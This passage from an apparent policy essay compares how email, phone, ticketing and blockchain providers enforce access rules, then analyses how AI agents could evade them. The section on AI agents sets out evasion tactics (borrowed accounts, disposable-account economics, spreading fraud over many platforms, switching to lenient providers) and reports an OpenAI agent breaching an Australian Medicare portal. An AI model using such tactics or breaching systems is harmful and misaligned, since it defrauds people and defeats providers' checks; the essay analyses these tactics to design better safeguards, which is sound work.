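| Decentralised exchanges | Builders and relays | Traders, including the bots | Banned transactions slower but not stopped | Waiting for a firm that does not filter |

Having few providers does not clearly make access rules more effective. TNS (2026), another company that sells robocall protection, reports that 85 percent of call traffic between the largest US carriers carried a signature in 2025, against 17.5 percent between smaller ones. But TNS attributes the gap to the smaller carriers' older networks, and a signature does not stop a call. Ticketmaster dominates ticket sales at large American venues, yet brokers have collected hundreds of thousands of tickets.

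Whether the sender can choose its provider matters more. A message to a Gmail user has to get past Gmail, however many other email companies there are. But a robocaller needs only one lenient phone company out of thousands, and a Tornado Cash user needs only one block builder that does not filter. When senders can choose, access rules are only as strict as the most lenient provider unless the others refuse its traffic, as the FCC now wants phone companies to do.

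An email provider also loses little by refusing a message. It can reject the message automatically, tell the sender why, and let an honest sender correct the problem and try again. A phone company has only moments to decide whether to block a call, and a mistake could block a hospital. FCC rules forbid blocking emergency calls to 911 unless the phone company knows without a doubt that they are unlawful. Losing little by refusing is not enough on its own, though, since a builder loses almost nothing by leaving out a transaction.

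The provider's own interest fits the results best. Spam annoys Gmail's users and brings Google no fee from the spammer. The first phone company on a robocall's route gets paid for carrying it, and block builders get paid for including a bot's trades. If the FTC is right, Ticketmaster profited from ticket brokers too. Stockbrokers likewise earned fees from naked access, and the SEC had to require all of them to run checks.

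Four cases are too few to separate these causes, especially since email has all the advantages at once. The cases still suggest that legislators should look at who pays an access provider before relying on it. If the provider profits from abuse, the penalties for failing to check must outweigh that income.

### How AI agents could avoid access rules

An AI agent can act through a person's account and browser, as Key Investment Group's buyers allegedly used other people's Ticketmaster accounts. Account-wide limits still apply to an agent that carries no identifier, but they achieve little if another account is easy to get.

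Suppose an email provider lets a new account send 100 messages a day and takes 30 days to recognise an abusive one. An agent can then send 3,000 messages from each account. If its owner earns a tenth of a cent per message, each account brings in $3. This is profitable if accounts cost 50 cents each, but not if the provider also requires a $5 deposit that only honest customers get back. Catching abusive accounts after three days would also make it unprofitable, because each would bring in only 30 cents, less than the 50 cents it cost.

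An agent can also spread its actions over many services. If it sends 20 fraudulent messages on each of 50 platforms, no platform sees more than 20 of the 1,000. The phone network's tracing system is a useful model. Each service could have 24 hours to tell an investigator which account sent a message or which other service passed it on, and services that repeatedly ignored these requests would lose access to the others. This would not stop the first messages, but it could connect them to one operator much sooner than 50 separate investigations would. This rule would need strict limits on who may request the information, because the same information could expose a journalist's source.

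Moving to a provider with weak checks is the hardest tactic to prevent. Robocallers have done it for years, and an agent could compare hundreds of providers and switch within minutes. Stricter providers can refuse the weak provider's traffic, but this only works if the weak provider depends on them. A small payment company usually does, because it has to reach banks and card networks. But a company that rents out computers can run an agent without permission from any other provider listed in the table of digital access points.

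Some agents bypass normal access points. *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (Information Age, 2026) reports that an OpenAI agent breached an Australian Medicare data portal in June 2026. Preventing such breaches depends more on the portal's security and the agent's developer than on access rules.

### When a leaky rule is worth having

Defenders of access rules can reply that a rule does not have to stop everyone to be useful, which is a good reply when the harm grows with the number of successful attempts. Suppose an agent sends a million fraudulent messages, and one in 100,000 finds a victim who loses $3,690, the average loss that Murray and colleagues give for phone scams in early 2025. The fraudster makes $36,900 from ten victims. A check that stops 90 percent of the messages still lets 100,000 through, but they yield only one victim and $3,690. If sending the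 million messages costs $5,000, the fraudster now loses money.

The reply fails when a single success does most of the damage. If an agent tries to copy a hospital's patient records, and each attempt independently has a 90 percent chance of being stopped, the agent has a 99.5 percent chance of succeeding at least once in 50 attempts. Such a check would be worth having only if the hospital also locked the agent out after the first few failures.

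It also fails if offenders can adapt more easily than honest users can comply. The 90 percent in the fraud example has to hold after fraudsters change their methods, and early results can be misleading about whether it will. For example, the fall in unauthenticated email shows that senders adopted authentication, but those senders included spammers.

Honest users may find it harder to adapt. Some relay services, which help deaf people make phone calls, told the FCC they could not get the credentials needed to sign calls. One of them, Convo, said its phone company planned to give its users' calls a C, the rating with the highest share of robocalls. Meanwhile, the companies with the highest share of robocalls were still giving most of their own calls an A.
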